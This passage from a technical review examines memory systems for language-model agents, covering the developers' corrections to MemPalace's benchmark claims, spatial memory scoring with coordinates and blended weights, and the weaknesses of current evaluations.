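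### Corrections to MemPalace's claims and what remains

MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) shows that its developers accepted most of the criticism quickly. The main corrections, from April 7 and 14, were:

- *A 34% boost from the palace.* The figure compared a search of everything with a search limited to a wing and room. The developers called the claim misleading, since any similar database offers such filters, but it stayed on several of their pages for another week.
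- *Thirtyfold compression without loss.* The compressed format does lose information, and in the developers' own example it used 73 tokens where plain English used 66.
- *A perfect score on LongMemEval.* The developers had made the final improvements after looking at three specific wrong answers. They replaced the claim with the 98.4% on questions they hadn't used for tuning.
- *A perfect score on LoCoMo.* The search returned up to 50 sessions from conversations that had only 19 to 32, so it always returned everything. With ten results and plain search, the score is 60.3%.
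- *Comparisons with rival systems.* The tables had set MemPalace's retrieval scores beside other systems' scores for answering questions.

The last problem is hard to avoid. Dey and Viradecha present every score in their own comparison of memory systems as Recall@5, but TechEmpower lists the same figures for two of the systems, Mastra and Hindsight, as question-answering scores. This weakens Dey and Viradecha's conclusion that storing original text works better than extracting facts from it.

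Even so, keeping the original text is an advantage of the design, because a system that extracts facts has to select them before anyone knows which ones will matter later. In one small check by TechEmpower, Mem0 stored only three of five facts. The original text also lets an agent check a doubtful note against its source, which the agents in Section 5 couldn't do after a reset. But the agent still has to find the relevant text among many outdated statements.

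MemPalace also doesn't need a language model to save text, so saving costs almost nothing and works offline. TechEmpower estimated that about 7,200 conversations would take 18 hours to load into Mem0 and 150 hours into Hindsight, because both call a model for each conversation. MemPalace loads only between 170 and 900 tokens at the start of a session, depending on which of Dey and Viradecha's figures one uses. It also instructs the agent to search before saying it doesn't know something. That instruction addresses a common reason notes go unused, although Dey and Viradecha don't report measuring its effect.

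### Distance as part of a score

Some systems do store real positions. In Kwon and Bang (2026), in *What Spatial Memory Must Store*, language-model agents act in a shared three-dimensional world made of blocks, and each memory has the coordinates of the thing it describes. Such systems usually rank memories with a blended score,

*score* = *w*ᵣ × (similarity in meaning) + *w*ₛ × (closeness) + …,

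where the weights *w* set how much each part counts, and further terms cover how recent and how important the memory is.

A small weight on closeness may not change which memory an agent retrieves. Suppose an agent stands beside a well and looks up what it noted there. The right memory has a similarity of 0.6 and a closeness of 1, while a memory of a distant well has a similarity of 0.8 and a closeness of 0.1. With weights of 0.9 for similarity and 0.1 for closeness, the memory of the distant well scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.64. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the right memory scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.31.

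Kwon and Bang measured this in an experiment whose analysis they had fixed in advance, using Hit@5, the share of queries with a correct memory among the first five results. The standard blend in their company's product scored 3.75 points below a search that ignored position, a difference that could be due to chance. They had no commercial reason to report that result. When closeness had the largest weight, Hit@5 rose by 32 points, but this gain applies to queries about places. For a question about tax law, the same weights would favor whatever the agent had stored nearby.

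### What coordinates add

Coordinates were most useful for questions that the stored text couldn't answer. In one test, many memories had nearly identical wording and differed mainly in location. Searching by meaning found the right memory in 53% of 150 cases, while searching by coordinates found it every time.

Another test asked whether an agent could see an object from where it stood. The system answered in these steps:

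1. Look up the positions of the agent and the object, and the direction the agent is facing.
2. Check that the object is in front of the agent.
3. Follow a straight line from the agent to the object, one block at a time.
4. If the line meets a solid block, report that the object is hidden.

The full procedure was right for 98.2% of 849 objects behind walls. A text memory without coordinates and a version of the procedure that stopped after step 2 were never right. Kwon and Bang then ran the check in their live world on 96 hidden objects. The run exposed a bug, and after they fixed it, the check reported none of the objects as visible.

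They concede that the result is close to true by definition, since no system can work out what is behind a wall without knowing where the wall is. A language model given the coordinates as ordinary text did as well as the line-drawing program, at 99% and 98.5%, so the agent needed the positions but not a spatial format for them.

*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a robot memory in which each observation has a text, a position and a time, with a separate index for each. To find what a robot recently saw near the kitchen, the system can search for matching descriptions, keep those within a certain distance of the kitchen, and then apply a time limit. The system estimates the kitchen's location by averaging the positions of observations that mention a kitchen, so nobody has to define it in advance.

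eMEM scored 80.8 out of 100 on 988 test questions in simulated homes, 19 points higher than plain retrieval. It also writes summaries, tracks objects and gives the agent ten search tools, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

A position filter might also help a very large memory by reducing the candidates to a few hundred, so that the software can compare all of them exactly. Fast vector search, by contrast, is approximate and can miss good matches. In a stress test by Rasheed and Kabtoul, fast search with the default settings found 89% of the ten closest items among 1,000, but 34% among 10,000 and 6% among 100,000. The test used random data, which is unusually hard to search.

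### A "spatial" gain without any use of space

Kwon and Bang also withdrew an earlier result that they had reported as a success for spatial memory. They had sorted 240 technical documents into six "buildings" by topic, placed the buildings on a grid, and sent each query to the building whose documents matched it best. This method found 39.3% of the relevant documents in the first ten results, compared with 33.7% for a plain vector search, and ranked 39 documents instead of 239.

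Their later audit found that the search never used the coordinates, because position had a weight of zero. The test's setup also guaranteed that every document counted as relevant to a query was in the same building, which favored any method that searched one building at a time. Two of the three statistically significant gains were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The remaining benefit was a way to narrow a search by topic with little computation, as MemPalace's rooms do.

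The same confusion can affect any test of a memory palace. If an agent does better with notes in a palace than with an unsorted pile, the sorting may be responsible. A fair test would give one agent its notes in rooms and another the same notes in the same groups with neutral names, and return equal amounts of text to both. This resembles the comparison between the method of loci and the pegword technique in people. None of these language-model studies includes such a test, so they provide no evidence that place helps a model recall non-spatial content.

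### Evidence from long agent tasks

Most of these tests consist of separate questions about stored material, so they don't show whether an agent would finish a task of several hundred steps more often. The simulated household tasks in Section 8 come closest to such a test. They bear on the claim that labels narrow a search, and the advantage of keeping notes in folders nearly disappeared when the context was slightly larger.

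Kwon and Bang ran a small preliminary test of coordinates for actions in their world. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 100%, but they attribute the gain to linking each memory to the right object, not to geometry. Coding and research agents rarely need spatial information, such as what is behind a wall, and a file's path already gives them an exact address.

These studies also didn't measure whether agents followed a user's rules, and a palace could make those rules harder to follow. Suppose a user says "ask before deleting" while working on the bakery's website, and the software files the message in the bakery's wing. If the agent later works on the fitness app and searches only the fitness app's wing, the search can't return the rule. MemPalace loads a short text written by the user at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't need a search to find a rule included there.
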